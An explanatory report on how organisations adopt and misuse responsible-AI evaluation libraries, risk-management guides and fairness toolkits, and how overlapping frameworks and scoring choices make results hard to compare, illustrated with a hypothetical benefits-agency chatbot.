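Projects that depend on a library are better evidence of use, because they would stop working without it. Inspect does well by this measure, since Petri runs on it and COMPL-AI's developers are rebuilding their test suite on it. But a count of dependent projects misses most company code, which is private, and includes many abandoned experiments.

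Some library developers publish lists of users. Spisak and colleagues reported in 2024 that dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, used lm-evaluation-harness internally. This library runs a wide range of tests on language models and produced the scores for a popular public ranking of open models. A list of names is more useful than a download total because readers can check it with the companies. It still doesn't show whether the companies use the library for safety or to measure their models' capabilities.

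### Organisations that say they use them

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own test software after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. Apollo said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely secure sandboxes for agents and tools for studying a model's internal workings. Apollo's switch is stronger evidence than adoption by a new user would be, because Apollo gave up software that worked and had to retrain its staff.

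METR, another independent evaluator, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. It has built its own open-source platform on Inspect and contributes code to the library. The UK AI Security Institute says other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

Apollo and METR test AI models professionally, so their choice of Inspect is a good sign that it can handle difficult work, but a poor guide to whether a benefits agency with two engineers could use it.

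NIST's *Use Cases* page, the main source of examples for the risk management guide, collects accounts from government, industry and academia. According to the account NIST hosts, Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, used the guide to develop templates and standard operating procedures. *NIST AI RMF Adopt*, in which the consulting firm Rubinlake recommends the guide, adds that Workday compared its existing controls with the guide and is updating its supplier questionnaire. Other entries on NIST's page include a Google DeepMind template for finding gaps and a University of Michigan-Dearborn profile for systems that recognise traffic signs.

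San José, California, is the closest published parallel to the benefits agency. Staff compared the city's rules for AI with NIST's guide and found gaps. Their review recommended a formal citywide AI policy, training for staff, a way for users to give feedback, and thorough procedures for evaluating systems in the field. Digital Government Hub's *San Jose AI Governance Handbook* followed in 2025 and describes templates for assigning roles, reviewing AI systems, assessing their effects and asking suppliers for bids.

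These documents change what staff have to do. An official who wants to buy a chatbot can't easily skip a review that the procurement form requires. The requirement doesn't guarantee that San José's officials carry out the reviews well.

Adopters and publishers chose all of these cases. Organisations submit their own stories to NIST, which states that it does not validate or endorse their approach, and the UK AI Security Institute picked the users it quoted in its own announcement. A company that gave up after a dozen of the 72 subcategories has no reason to submit a story. The cases show that an organisation can use the tools and guides, but not how many do or how often attempts fail.

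NIST has also collected statements of support for its guide, but these are weaker evidence still. In one on NIST's website, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which helped develop the guide, praises it for giving enough detail for organisations to build on. In another, the trade association BSA | The Software Alliance hopes to work out with its members how best to promote the guide. Neither statement is about using the guide on an AI system.

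### The claim about the Fortune 500

A much larger figure in circulation is that 40% to 60% of the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest American companies by revenue), or 200 to 300 companies, have adopted NIST's guide.

The figure appears in Longterm Wiki's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, last updated in February 2026. In the page's underlying data, the figure is in a field called "llmSummary", which suggests that a large language model wrote it. It doesn't seem to come from a survey. None of the surveys described above sampled the Fortune 500 as a group, and NIST's collection of use cases is far too small to support such a number. Rubinlake advises its clients to adopt the guide and so has good reason to quote an impressive figure, but it lists examples of adopters without giving a share of the Fortune 500.

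The true share could still be in that range. Large American companies have lawyers, compliance departments and customers who ask about AI risk, so they probably use the guide more than smaller companies do. But the figure is a guess, even if it turns out to be right, so the agency's director shouldn't tell a minister that half of America's biggest companies follow the guide.

Fortune (2024) reported that 323 companies in the Fortune 500 had mentioned AI in their annual reports, a rise of 152%. Anyone can check that count against the reports, and could make a similar count for NIST's guide in a few days by searching for its name. The result would be a clear measure of mentions, but it would miss companies that use the guide without telling investors and include some that mention it without using it.

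### Large firms, start-ups and public bodies

Most of the survey evidence comes from large organisations. Reuel and colleagues excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million. In Ponemon's sample, 53% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 5,000 employees. Half of the respondents to the AI Alliance's poll came from established companies, though these make up only 19% of its members. Start-ups make up 35% of members but a much smaller share of respondents.

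Large companies do have the advantage of being able to hire specialists and give someone the job of making the tools work. In McKinsey's survey, organisations that had put a particular role or team clearly in charge of responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those that hadn't. Organisations that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI also scored higher. Neither result shows cause and effect, since a company that already takes responsible AI seriously is more likely to appoint someone and to spend the money.

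However, money doesn't guarantee that responsible AI work gets priority. In more than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed, companies often gave it lower priority than the rest of AI development. Specialists at large firms complained that their teams were small and that others set their deadlines.

Start-ups have a harder time adopting these tools. In a 2021 study that Deng and colleagues describe, people at small businesses and start-ups accepted that they should check their models for bias and be able to explain the results, but the pressure to survive left little room for either. Free libraries should help these companies most, since they can least afford to write their own, but only if their engineers have time to learn them.

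Public bodies are the least studied of the three groups, and much of what is known comes from a few active ones. San José's website also carries free templates from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, for any agency that wants to start governing its use of AI. According to the city's introductory document, they include an AI policy, an incident response plan, a fact sheet for suppliers to fill in and a standard vendor agreement. The benefits agency could send the fact sheet to its model supplier almost unchanged. An agency that adopts the templates may be using NIST's guide indirectly without having opened it, and would probably answer "no" in a survey like Ponemon's.

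The evidence about regions is contradictory. Asia-Pacific had the highest overall maturity in McKinsey's survey, but several studies in the review found that technically trained practitioners in Asia played down responsible AI, often because their employers put innovation first. McKinsey's respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, and may see their organisations more favourably than engineers do. There are too few studies of Asian practitioners to tell which finding is more accurate.

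### Why organisations adopt them

The practitioners in the 161 studies described four arguments that can persuade managers to support responsible AI work: it can take less effort than managers fear, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and the law requires it or soon may. Deng and colleagues present these as ways to win support, so they don't prove why any particular company adopted a tool.

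The legal argument seems to work best in companies that already have a strong compliance department. It can also work before a law takes effect, because the prospect of one gives managers a reason other than ethics to spend money. Many European practitioners first came across ideas such as data protection in AI through the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Australian practitioners often mentioned their government's AI Ethics Principles, which suggests that even a short public statement can get engineers' attention.

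Specific requests from customers can be just as persuasive. In two of the studies, teams got more support for making their models explainable once managers saw that customers wanted it. Arguments about reputation carry a risk, because some companies have adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for publicity.

In the AI Alliance's 2024 poll, legal concerns were the strongest motive, followed by regulation and then customer satisfaction. In the winter of 2025–26, McKinsey found that some regulatory frameworks were seen as less influential than before, and interpreted this as a shift towards adopting responsible AI for its business value. McKinsey has a commercial interest in that interpretation because it sells responsible AI as a business investment. A simpler explanation could be that the European Commission had proposed delaying the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems only weeks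 before the survey began.

Libraries and guides probably spread for different reasons. Apollo switched to Inspect because it saved months of programming, and engineers can make that kind of decision themselves. A risk management guide creates work before it saves any, so someone with authority, such as an executive, a regulator or a large customer, usually has to want it. Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, called such guides "a good starting point" in TechTarget's *Enterprise businesses use NIST AI RMF to guide AI use*. The article suggests that they could become industry standards as large companies adopt them. Smaller suppliers would then have to follow the guides to keep those companies as customers.

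Lack of knowledge is now a bigger obstacle than lack of tools. Nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI, up from about 50% a year earlier, while executive support improved. The benefits agency may find it easier to get the director's approval and download Inspect than to prepare the people who will write the tests and read the results, so it should budget for their training.

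## What happens when practitioners use them

The benefits agency could train its staff, follow NIST's guide and run its tests every month without making claimants any safer. Claimants become safer only if staff use a tool correctly, the result changes the chatbot's design or the decision to launch it, and that change prevents harm. Researchers know much more about whether people use the tools correctly than about the effects on design, launch decisions and harm.

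| Outcome | Example at the agency | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use | An engineer chooses a suitable grader and reports the unscored replies | Watch the engineer work |
| A changed design | The team rewrites the chatbot's instructions after finding 12 unsafe replies in 200 | Compare the versions before and after the test |
| A changed release decision | The director postpones the launch | Read the dated record and ask what the plan was before the test |
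| Less harm | Fewer people in distress get an unsafe reply | Measure unsafe replies at agencies with and without the tools |

An engineer might run a test correctly and see the director launch the chatbot despite poor results. Or the team might rewrite the chatbot's instructions in a way that improves the test score but not the replies to real claimants.

### Misread charts and badly chosen metrics

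Interpretability tools show, often in a chart, which pieces of information most affected a model's prediction. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* describes a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists using these tools. The data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour that the charts should have helped them recognise as a fault.

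The same could happen at the agency. Suppose a chart shows that its distress filter relies heavily on the time of day and rarely flags messages sent at night. An engineer might reason that people in distress write when they expect a reply. But the cause could be that the training examples came from staff who work only office hours.

Making a tool easier to use doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) describes an evaluation in which almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did from the tool alone. According to another study it reviews, people may trust a tool too much because it is easy to use.

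Practitioners make different mistakes with fairness toolkits. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* reports a study of 11 practitioners trying Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. They had dealt with fairness problems at work and had an average of three years' machine learning experience. Each first built a model from about 650 records of Portuguese school students to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring. They then explored both toolkits for about half an hour and used one to look for and reduce unfairness, while thinking aloud.

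Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair simply by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether the remaining data might reveal the same information indirectly. If the agency deleted claimants' first language from its records, for example, a model could still infer it from their spelling. The agency would also lose the information it needs to check whether the chatbot treats some language groups worse than others.

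The toolkits also influenced which problem participants chose to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a student's grade. Five of them switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. But a category such as "likely to fail" can hide the difference between a student just below the pass mark and one far below it, which matters when tutoring is scarce. Most participants then copied code straight from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean.

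These were beginners with little time and no colleagues to consult, and several said they would normally ask experts in education or law. Some of the mistakes might disappear with practice. Time pressure would probably remain, since 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about it in an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

In 2023 Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it was suitable. These practitioners then tried to justify the model as fair using the metrics they had picked.

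This is possible because a system can do well on one metric and badly on another. Suppose the agency's filter checks 100,000 messages from fluent writers, of which 100 show a risk of self-harm, and 100,000 from less fluent writers, of which 200 do. In both groups it catches 90% of the risky messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so by those two measures it treats the groups equally. But about 15% of its alarms about less fluent writers are right, compared with 8% for fluent writers, because risky messages are twice as common among less fluent writers. A claimant in danger cares most about the share of risky messages caught, while staff deciding how seriously to take an alarm care about the share of alarms that are right. An agency that calculated ten metrics could publish only the favourable ones, and every figure it published would be accurate.

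Studies from 2023 to 2025 still report that practitioners over-trust and misinterpret these tools. In interviews published in 2025, practitioners often did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares how often two groups get a favourable decision, and equal opportunity, which compares how often the people in each group who should get one do. More than 120 of the 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training for it. Generative AI has widened the gap because practitioners struggle to define a "fair" output when a model can write almost anything.

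Most of the 161 studies concern older, predictive systems, so they are weak evidence of how often people misuse Inspect or a runtime filter. People could plausibly make similar mistakes with these tools, such as leaving Inspect's default setting in place so that a chatbot grades its own replies.

### Whose work the toolkits describe

Someone can use a toolkit exactly as its designers intended and still have no power to act on the result. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits to see who their designers expected to do the work and how. They searched as a practitioner might, using phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and narrowed 57 candidates to varied toolkits that showed some sign of use.

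Many of the toolkits presented ethics as a social problem that needs a wide range of people, but mostly offered technical tasks for individual technical staff. Few gave guidance on how to involve other people or deal with power inside an organisation. Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkit designers support the non-technical work, help users involve people without technical backgrounds, and treat ethics as collective action.

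The agency's engineer could run into this gap after finding an unsafe rate of 6%. A toolkit can help her calculate the confidence interval, but it won't help if her manager has promised the minister a launch on Monday. She needs a rule, agreed before the test, that lets someone other than that manager stop the launch.

Wong and colleagues collected the toolkits in 2021, before NIST published its guide, which makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. They also analysed the toolkits' contents, not what happened when people used them, and a well-run team could fill the gaps itself. But practitioners describe the same problem. In several studies covered by *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, leaders resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

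Some companies now require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. Others have set up boards to review AI systems, but these boards are fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. We also can't tell from the number of boards how many launches they have stopped or changed.

### Where tools seem to have helped

The more encouraging cases involve tools that practitioners helped design or adapted themselves. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with practitioners, at a time when few teams used one in their daily work. A 2024 study by Madaio and other colleagues describes the practitioners mentioned earlier, who rewrote checklist items to fit their own procedures.

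A customised checklist is better evidence of correct use than a row of ticks, because customising it takes thought. But a team can also customise a checklist by removing the hardest item. The benefits agency might delete a question about who responds to alarms at night because it has no night staff, even though the lack of night staff is the reason it needs the question.

Farsight (2024) helps people identify harms while they are prototyping an application built on a language model. Wang and colleagues designed it with ten AI practitioners, and it works inside the software people already use for prototyping. Design changes are easier to make at that stage. If the agency thought of the man who can't see the point of going on before it built its chatbot, it could plan a handover to staff from the start instead of adding a filter later.

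Also in 2024, Bogucka and colleagues designed a template for AI impact assessments with developers and compliance specialists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that users praised the template for matching the requirements of the EU AI Act and being practical. Their approval is good evidence that they could complete an assessment, but not that doing so led them to change a system.

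There is some evidence that guidance affects what people notice. In a 2023 study, practitioners said that Google's People + AI Guidebook, a guide for product teams, revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. Noticing such risks is a step towards changing a design, though the evidence relies on the practitioners' own accounts.

RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) describes a longer trial at the technology company Kainos. Project managers there used a deck of cards covering 16 aspects of responsible innovation and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They found that the cards gave their teams a structure for reflecting, making decisions and drawing up an action plan. Handling physical cards engaged people more than reading points on a board. The cards also prompted teams to ask whether AI was the right tool, a question that could change a release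 decision. However, the managers worried about the extra time and how clients might react.

Kainos concluded that the approach may not speed up a project but can improve its overall results. RAi UK, which funded the research, reports no comparison with similar teams that did not use the cards, so the projects might have gone just as well without them.

Particular design features may help too. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ran four workshops in which 17 early-career researchers, nearly all of them students, tried two toolkits. Examples and open-ended questions helped the participants understand the values involved and how to build them into an AI system. However, each workshop lasted two and a half hours, and the participants didn't have to ship a product or persuade a manager.

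### How the work becomes box-ticking

Even a well-designed checklist becomes a formality if nobody has time to act on the answers. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias checks. RAi UK adds that evaluations can start so late in development that the problems they find are expensive to fix. If the benefits agency first tests its chatbot a week before launch, completing the checklist will be much easier than redesigning the handover to staff.

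Fairness testing is less useful when staff lack training or authority. Studies in finance, personnel management and healthcare found that organisations formally required the testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. The staff they did assign could fill in the form but could not do the testing. Staff who know how to test but cannot delay a release soon learn that their findings make little difference.

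Guidance can also be too general for the product. More than 100 of the studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* describe advice or tools that people could not easily apply to real development work. For example, developers of conversational systems want to evaluate whole dialogues, but standard fairness libraries were not built to do this.

A checklist, like legal paperwork, is harder to complete without doing the work if it asks for results. Agency staff could tick "Have you assessed harm to users?" after testing only for wrong deadlines, but a tick would not answer an item that asks how many replies about suicide were read by clinicians and who acted on the unsafe ones.

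Box-ticking can also bring legal benefits. Edelman's research describes how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating formal personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good conduct even where practices had not changed. Legal rewards for following an AI guide could likewise go to organizations that adopt its procedures without changing their practices.

A common proposal is to design tools with the people who will use them. Contributors to RAi UK's white paper thought that developers create most toolkits without much input from users. Of the 161 studies reviewed, 19 proposed tools for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and many of these involved practitioners in the design. Involving practitioners should make guidance more specific, and people may need less training if a tool uses their own terms, but it doesn't give them more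 time or the authority to stop a launch.

Berman and colleagues note that designers often try to fit tools into existing working habits, although many of the tools exist because those habits are inadequate. Fitting a tool to those habits could even make it less demanding. One study they reviewed found that users worked more efficiently with an automated tool than with an interactive one, but might understand less because they explored less.

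If the agency's engineers help design a safety test, they might reasonably want one that runs in five minutes without clinicians. They would use it more often, but it could miss the indirect messages that matter most. The engineers should decide how a test fits into their software, but clinicians and people who have lived on benefits should help decide what it must detect. The director should also be involved, because someone must have the power to act on the results.

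### Looking for an effect on harm

Researchers have mostly studied whether people can use these tools, rather than what effect the tools have. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications on 27 tools, and only four directly discussed whether using a tool causes the result its designers want. Most evaluations were small, and participants typically worked alone on an invented task, often with a public dataset. Such studies can show whether people understand a chart, but not whether a team would use it to change a product.

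Neither this research nor the review of 161 studies reports a link between using a guide or library and having fewer incidents. In October 2025 RAi UK likewise called the evidence on the effectiveness, costs and benefits of such tools insufficient. Few researchers have run the kind of study that could detect a reduction in harm, so the tools may still reduce harm.

Counting reported incidents would not be enough, because good tools also help people notice failures. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 unsafe replies a month, and staff notice and record 10 of them. After adopting a guide and better monitoring, the agency cuts unsafe replies to 25, but staff now notice and record 20 of them, so recorded incidents double even though the chatbot gives half as many unsafe replies.

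A randomised trial could avoid this problem. A government could recruit many public bodies that run chatbots and draw lots for which start using a guide and a test library now and which start a year later. The first group would also need training, time for the work and a named person with the authority to delay a release. Independent testers would send similar sets of private messages to every chatbot through its public website before the trial and again at the end of the year. Clinicians would then mark the replies without knowing which group each chatbot belonged to.

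If the unsafe rate fell from 6% to 3% in the first group and from 6% to 5% in the second, the estimated effect would be

(3% − 6%) − (5% − 6%) = −2 percentage points

Researchers use the second group's improvement to estimate what would have happened anyway, for example because suppliers released better models. They call this method "difference in differences". They can also use it without random assignment, by comparing bodies that chose to adopt a guide with bodies that didn't, but this is less reliable because the adopters may already have been improving faster.

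The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 4%, using the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 1,860 conversations if they were all independent. But conversations with the same chatbot tend to succeed or fail together. If the chatbots' true unsafe rates typically varied by about three points, the correlation between conversations with the same chatbot would be about 0.02. With 100 conversations per chatbot, each group would then need

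1,860 × (1 + 99 × 0.02)/100 ≈ 56 chatbots

The testers would also measure every chatbot before the trial, so they could adjust for lasting differences between chatbots and probably use fewer chatbots. Sending more messages to a handful of chatbots would help much less.

Berman and colleagues point out that experiments usually assume a fixed treatment, whereas developers keep changing open-source software. The trial could keep the same version of the library for a year, apart from urgent security fixes. Another difficulty is that staff might move between public bodies or share the guide with colleagues in the second group, which would make the guide's effect look smaller than it is.

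The researchers should also record the other three outcomes. If the rate of unsafe replies didn't fall, they could see whether staff had misused the tests, teams had left the design unchanged, or directors had launched despite bad results. Each failure would need a different remedy. A lower rate would still be only indirect evidence of less harm, so the researchers would need to follow up with consenting claimants to learn whether more of them got help.

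## Overlapping and conflicting frameworks

A government running that trial would have to choose a guide and a test library for its public bodies from hundreds of candidates. Many of them overlap, and some conflict.

### How crowded the field is

*Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* (Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues, 2024), written for the nonprofit research organisation RAND Europe, counted 233 tools in the UK and the US by mid-January 2024. Of these, 163 were American, 66 were British and four were joint. The count included software, checklists, audit procedures, courses and even some sets of principles.

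Of the 163 American tools, 119 were technical and 49 were procedural (a tool could be both). The British tools were more evenly divided, with 37 technical and 38 procedural. One expert linked the difference to weaker American support for certification, but Gunashekar and colleagues could not confirm this. If the benefits agency looked only at American tools, it would find plenty of code for measuring unsafe replies but relatively few procedures for acting on the results.

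Although 111 of the 233 tools were used in multiple projects, RAND's researchers found few formal assessments of the tools' quality or effectiveness, and no systematic evaluation comparing similar tools. One of the assessments they found was a British institute's investigation of tools for auditing recruitment software. RAND's study took only eight weeks, so it may have missed others.

The OECD's catalogue covers the whole world and has grown quickly. Constantinides and colleagues counted 613 tools in a 2024 paper, Papademas and colleagues counted 938 in July 2025, and RAi UK reported over 1,000 the same year. The total is probably well above that now, since the OECD added at least 14 entries between 4 and 12 November 2026.

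Collections of risks have grown too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks and classifications. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 from 43 sources, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Collection | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe's list of UK and US tools | January 2024 | 233 tools |
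| OECD catalogue | 2024 | 613 tools |
| OECD catalogue | July 2025 | 938 tools |
| OECD catalogue | 2025 | Over 1,000 tools |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | August 2024 | About 770 risks from 43 frameworks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Since December 2025 | Over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks |

There is less choice than these totals suggest. For example, a tool the OECD listed in 2026 finds anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings and would not help make a chatbot safer. One of the November entries is a beginners' bias tool that calculates its main measure with Fairlearn, so it is partly a new front end for an older library. The 1,700 risks also overlap. MIT's researchers sort them into 24 groups, with an average of about 70 descriptions per group.

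Tools conflict when people need to share or compare their work and find that they have used different words, risk categories, thresholds or code. Otherwise, many tools can coexist, as when a hospital and a bank use different checklists without causing a problem.

### Two names for one technology

President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), dated 29 September, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Statutes still use "AI". The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress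 to consider.

AI developers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A manager at the benefits agency who saw guidance on "super intelligence" could therefore reasonably assume that it did not apply to a chatbot that explains housing payments.

Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's rebrand of AI as "superintelligence", but they now use both terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that introduced a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". A supplier that sells to both the federal and California governments will need both terms in its documents, and someone searching NIST's website for "AI" could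 miss the newer guidance on incidents.

So far the documented effect is inconsistent wording. This might lead someone to overlook a safety requirement or dispute a contract, but that is conjecture. The benefits agency could prevent most of the confusion with one line in its glossary.

### The same harm in different categories

Different risk lists can split up the same harms in ways that make totals impossible to compare. MIT's researchers sort risks into seven domains:

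1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-based Concordia AI, uses only four risk categories: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

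Suppose the agency sorts the 12 unsafe replies from its test. Under MIT's scheme, the five that described ways to self-harm could count as toxic content, the four that promised a call nobody would make could count as false information, and the three that missed an indirect cry for help could count as lack of capability or robustness. These categories belong to three different domains. Under the Shanghai scheme, all 12 would presumably be accidents, since nobody intended them.

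If another agency reported nine "accidents", a minister could not tell how many involved false promises unless someone reread the conversations. A conversion table wouldn't help, because the nine could have come from any mixture of MIT's groups.

The lists differ because most of MIT's domains describe the kind of harm or where it arises, while the Shanghai categories depend more on its cause. MIT's researchers also classify harms separately by cause, recording whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. An agency that recorded both the kind of harm and the cause could produce totals for either list.

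### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how each company will decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The companies measure danger differently, for example in hacking.

OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical", depends on what a model can do. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

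Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was based on consequences instead. A model reached the framework's hacking threshold if it gave attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model that helped thousands of unskilled criminals run fairly simple attacks could reach that threshold without coming near OpenAI's Critical threshold, though it might reach OpenAI's lower High threshold.

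Anthropic has moved away from relying on thresholds alone. It reorganised its voluntary policy in February 2026 after finding capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has separate parts for industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with outside review.

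A regulator who asked the three companies how dangerous their models' hacking abilities were could therefore receive a capability level, a judgement about expected harm and a written risk report. Even if all the answers were honest, the regulator could not use them to rank the models.

The companies agree in places. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds for biological weapons both concerned helping people with only basic technical training. The frameworks also change often. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, so any detailed comparison may soon be out of date.

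### One model, two scores

MMLU is a test of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In June 2023, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face investigated why a public ranking gave Meta's LLaMA 65B model a much lower MMLU score than Meta had reported. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, they reported that the model scored 63.6% with the original MMLU code, 63.7% with Stanford University's HELM library and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness.

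The three programs used the same questions, but worded the prompts slightly differently and had different rules for deciding which answer the model had chosen. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model's probabilities for the next word of its reply are 30% for "The", 20% for "B", 15% for "A", 10% for "C" and 5% for "D".

- The original code compares only the four letters. "B" is the most likely of them, so the answer is correct.
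- HELM takes the most likely word of all. That is "The", so the answer is wrong.
- The harness, as it then worked, compared the probability of each whole answer, including the text after the letter. If the text of answer A has a probability of 50% once the model has written "A", the whole answer has a probability of 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. If the text of answer B has a probability of only 10%, its total is 0.20 × 0.1 = 2%. The harness picks A, so the answer is wrong.

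The choice of software changed which model ranked higher. Falcon 40B scored 52.7% on the harness and LLaMA 65B scored 48.8%, but on HELM Falcon scored 57.1% and LLaMA 63.7%. The harness's maintainers later adopted the original method.

The problem has since appeared in tests of agents, where the result also depends on the software around the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that changing this software altered scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026 Anthropic found that scores on another test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, differed by six percentage points between the strictest and most generous limits on memory and processing power, which can be more than the difference between competing models.

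Safety scores are just as sensitive to such choices. In the earlier example with 20 unscored replies, Inspect would report an unsafe rate of 6.7%, while a library that counted every missing verdict as unsafe would report 16%.

### What the inconsistency costs

Some duplicated work is well documented, such as the tests that organisations wrote independently before Inspect Evals existed, but the total amount is unknown. Comparing frameworks takes more work as their number grows, because *n* frameworks form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Mapping every pair of the 74 frameworks in MIT's repository would take 2,701 tables, while mapping each one to a common list would take 74. However, comparing two frameworks through that list means chaining their mappings, which can link unrelated items.

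Incomparable results are also documented, as in the MMLU case, but the wider economic damage is less certain. The UK government argues that differing frameworks and terms make it harder for assurance services (companies that check AI systems) to work across borders, restrict trade in those services and slow the adoption of responsible AI. This is plausible, because a British auditor may have to learn new requirements for each foreign client, but the government's argument includes no estimate of the lost trade.

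An organisation could also choose whichever framework is easiest to satisfy. Balayn and colleagues' study of how practitioners picked fairness metrics provides evidence of something similar on a small scale. Evidence that whole organisations choose a guide because it is lenient is much harder to find, partly because no company would admit it. The benefits agency could easily do this when choosing a test library. If its chatbot had an unsafe rate of 6.7% on one library and 16% on another, and the director's limit was 10%, the choice of library would determine whether the chatbot launched.

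Competition could have a similar effect on AI developers. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One company's weak framework could therefore lower standards elsewhere, but the clause isn't evidence that this has happened.

When the MIT repository opened in 2024, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. Tools also leave gaps. Papademas and colleagues found that very few tools in the OECD's catalogue dealt with environmental harm, and that fewer dealt with explaining a model's decisions than with transparency in general. The catalogue's 24 trust marks, labels for systems that meet set criteria, mostly covered testing and operation, with little on planning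 or data collection.

The 30% figure shows what one framework misses and another includes. MIT's researchers built the repository from the same frameworks, so the figure can't reveal a risk that all of them miss. The researchers didn't add a group for risks from interactions between AI systems until 2025. It is conjecture whether anyone was harmed because a risk was missing from a list, and the agency could ignore a listed risk even if its list were perfect.

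### The case for variety

The same 30% figure is a reason to use more than one list. Suppose the agency's main list omits 30% of the relevant risks and a second list omits 40%. If the omissions were independent, the two lists together would omit only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. In practice the lists are partly based on each other, so the benefit would be smaller, but a second list written by people in a different field should still include some risks that the first omits.

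Sectors also need different guidance. A guide that suited both a power station and a benefits chatbot would have to be vague or very long. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) compares ten governance instruments, including a law, a management standard, a technical benchmark and a consumer label. These mostly serve different purposes, so an organisation may sensibly use several.

Comparing rival methods can also reveal errors in them. Hugging Face's researchers could trace the odd MMLU result to the scoring software because two other implementations produced a different result. If everyone had used the harness, LLaMA's score of 48.8% would have seemed an accurate measure of the model.

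A dominant framework, by contrast, can spread a mistake. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 review of tools from six continents, warns that the tools often lack meaningful quality checks and can create false confidence. According to Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, the review found that a significant percentage included "faulty AI fixes" that could undermine fairness and explainability.

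The World Privacy Forum criticised fixes including the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use as a rough sign of discrimination in hiring. They look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Developers put the rule into general-purpose software, where people can apply it to problems it was never meant for. Suppose 96% of a chatbot's replies to fluent writers are safe, compared with 92% of its replies to less fluent writers. The ratio is 92/96, or about 96%, so the chatbot passes easily, even though less fluent writers receive unsafe replies twice as often (8% compared with 4%).

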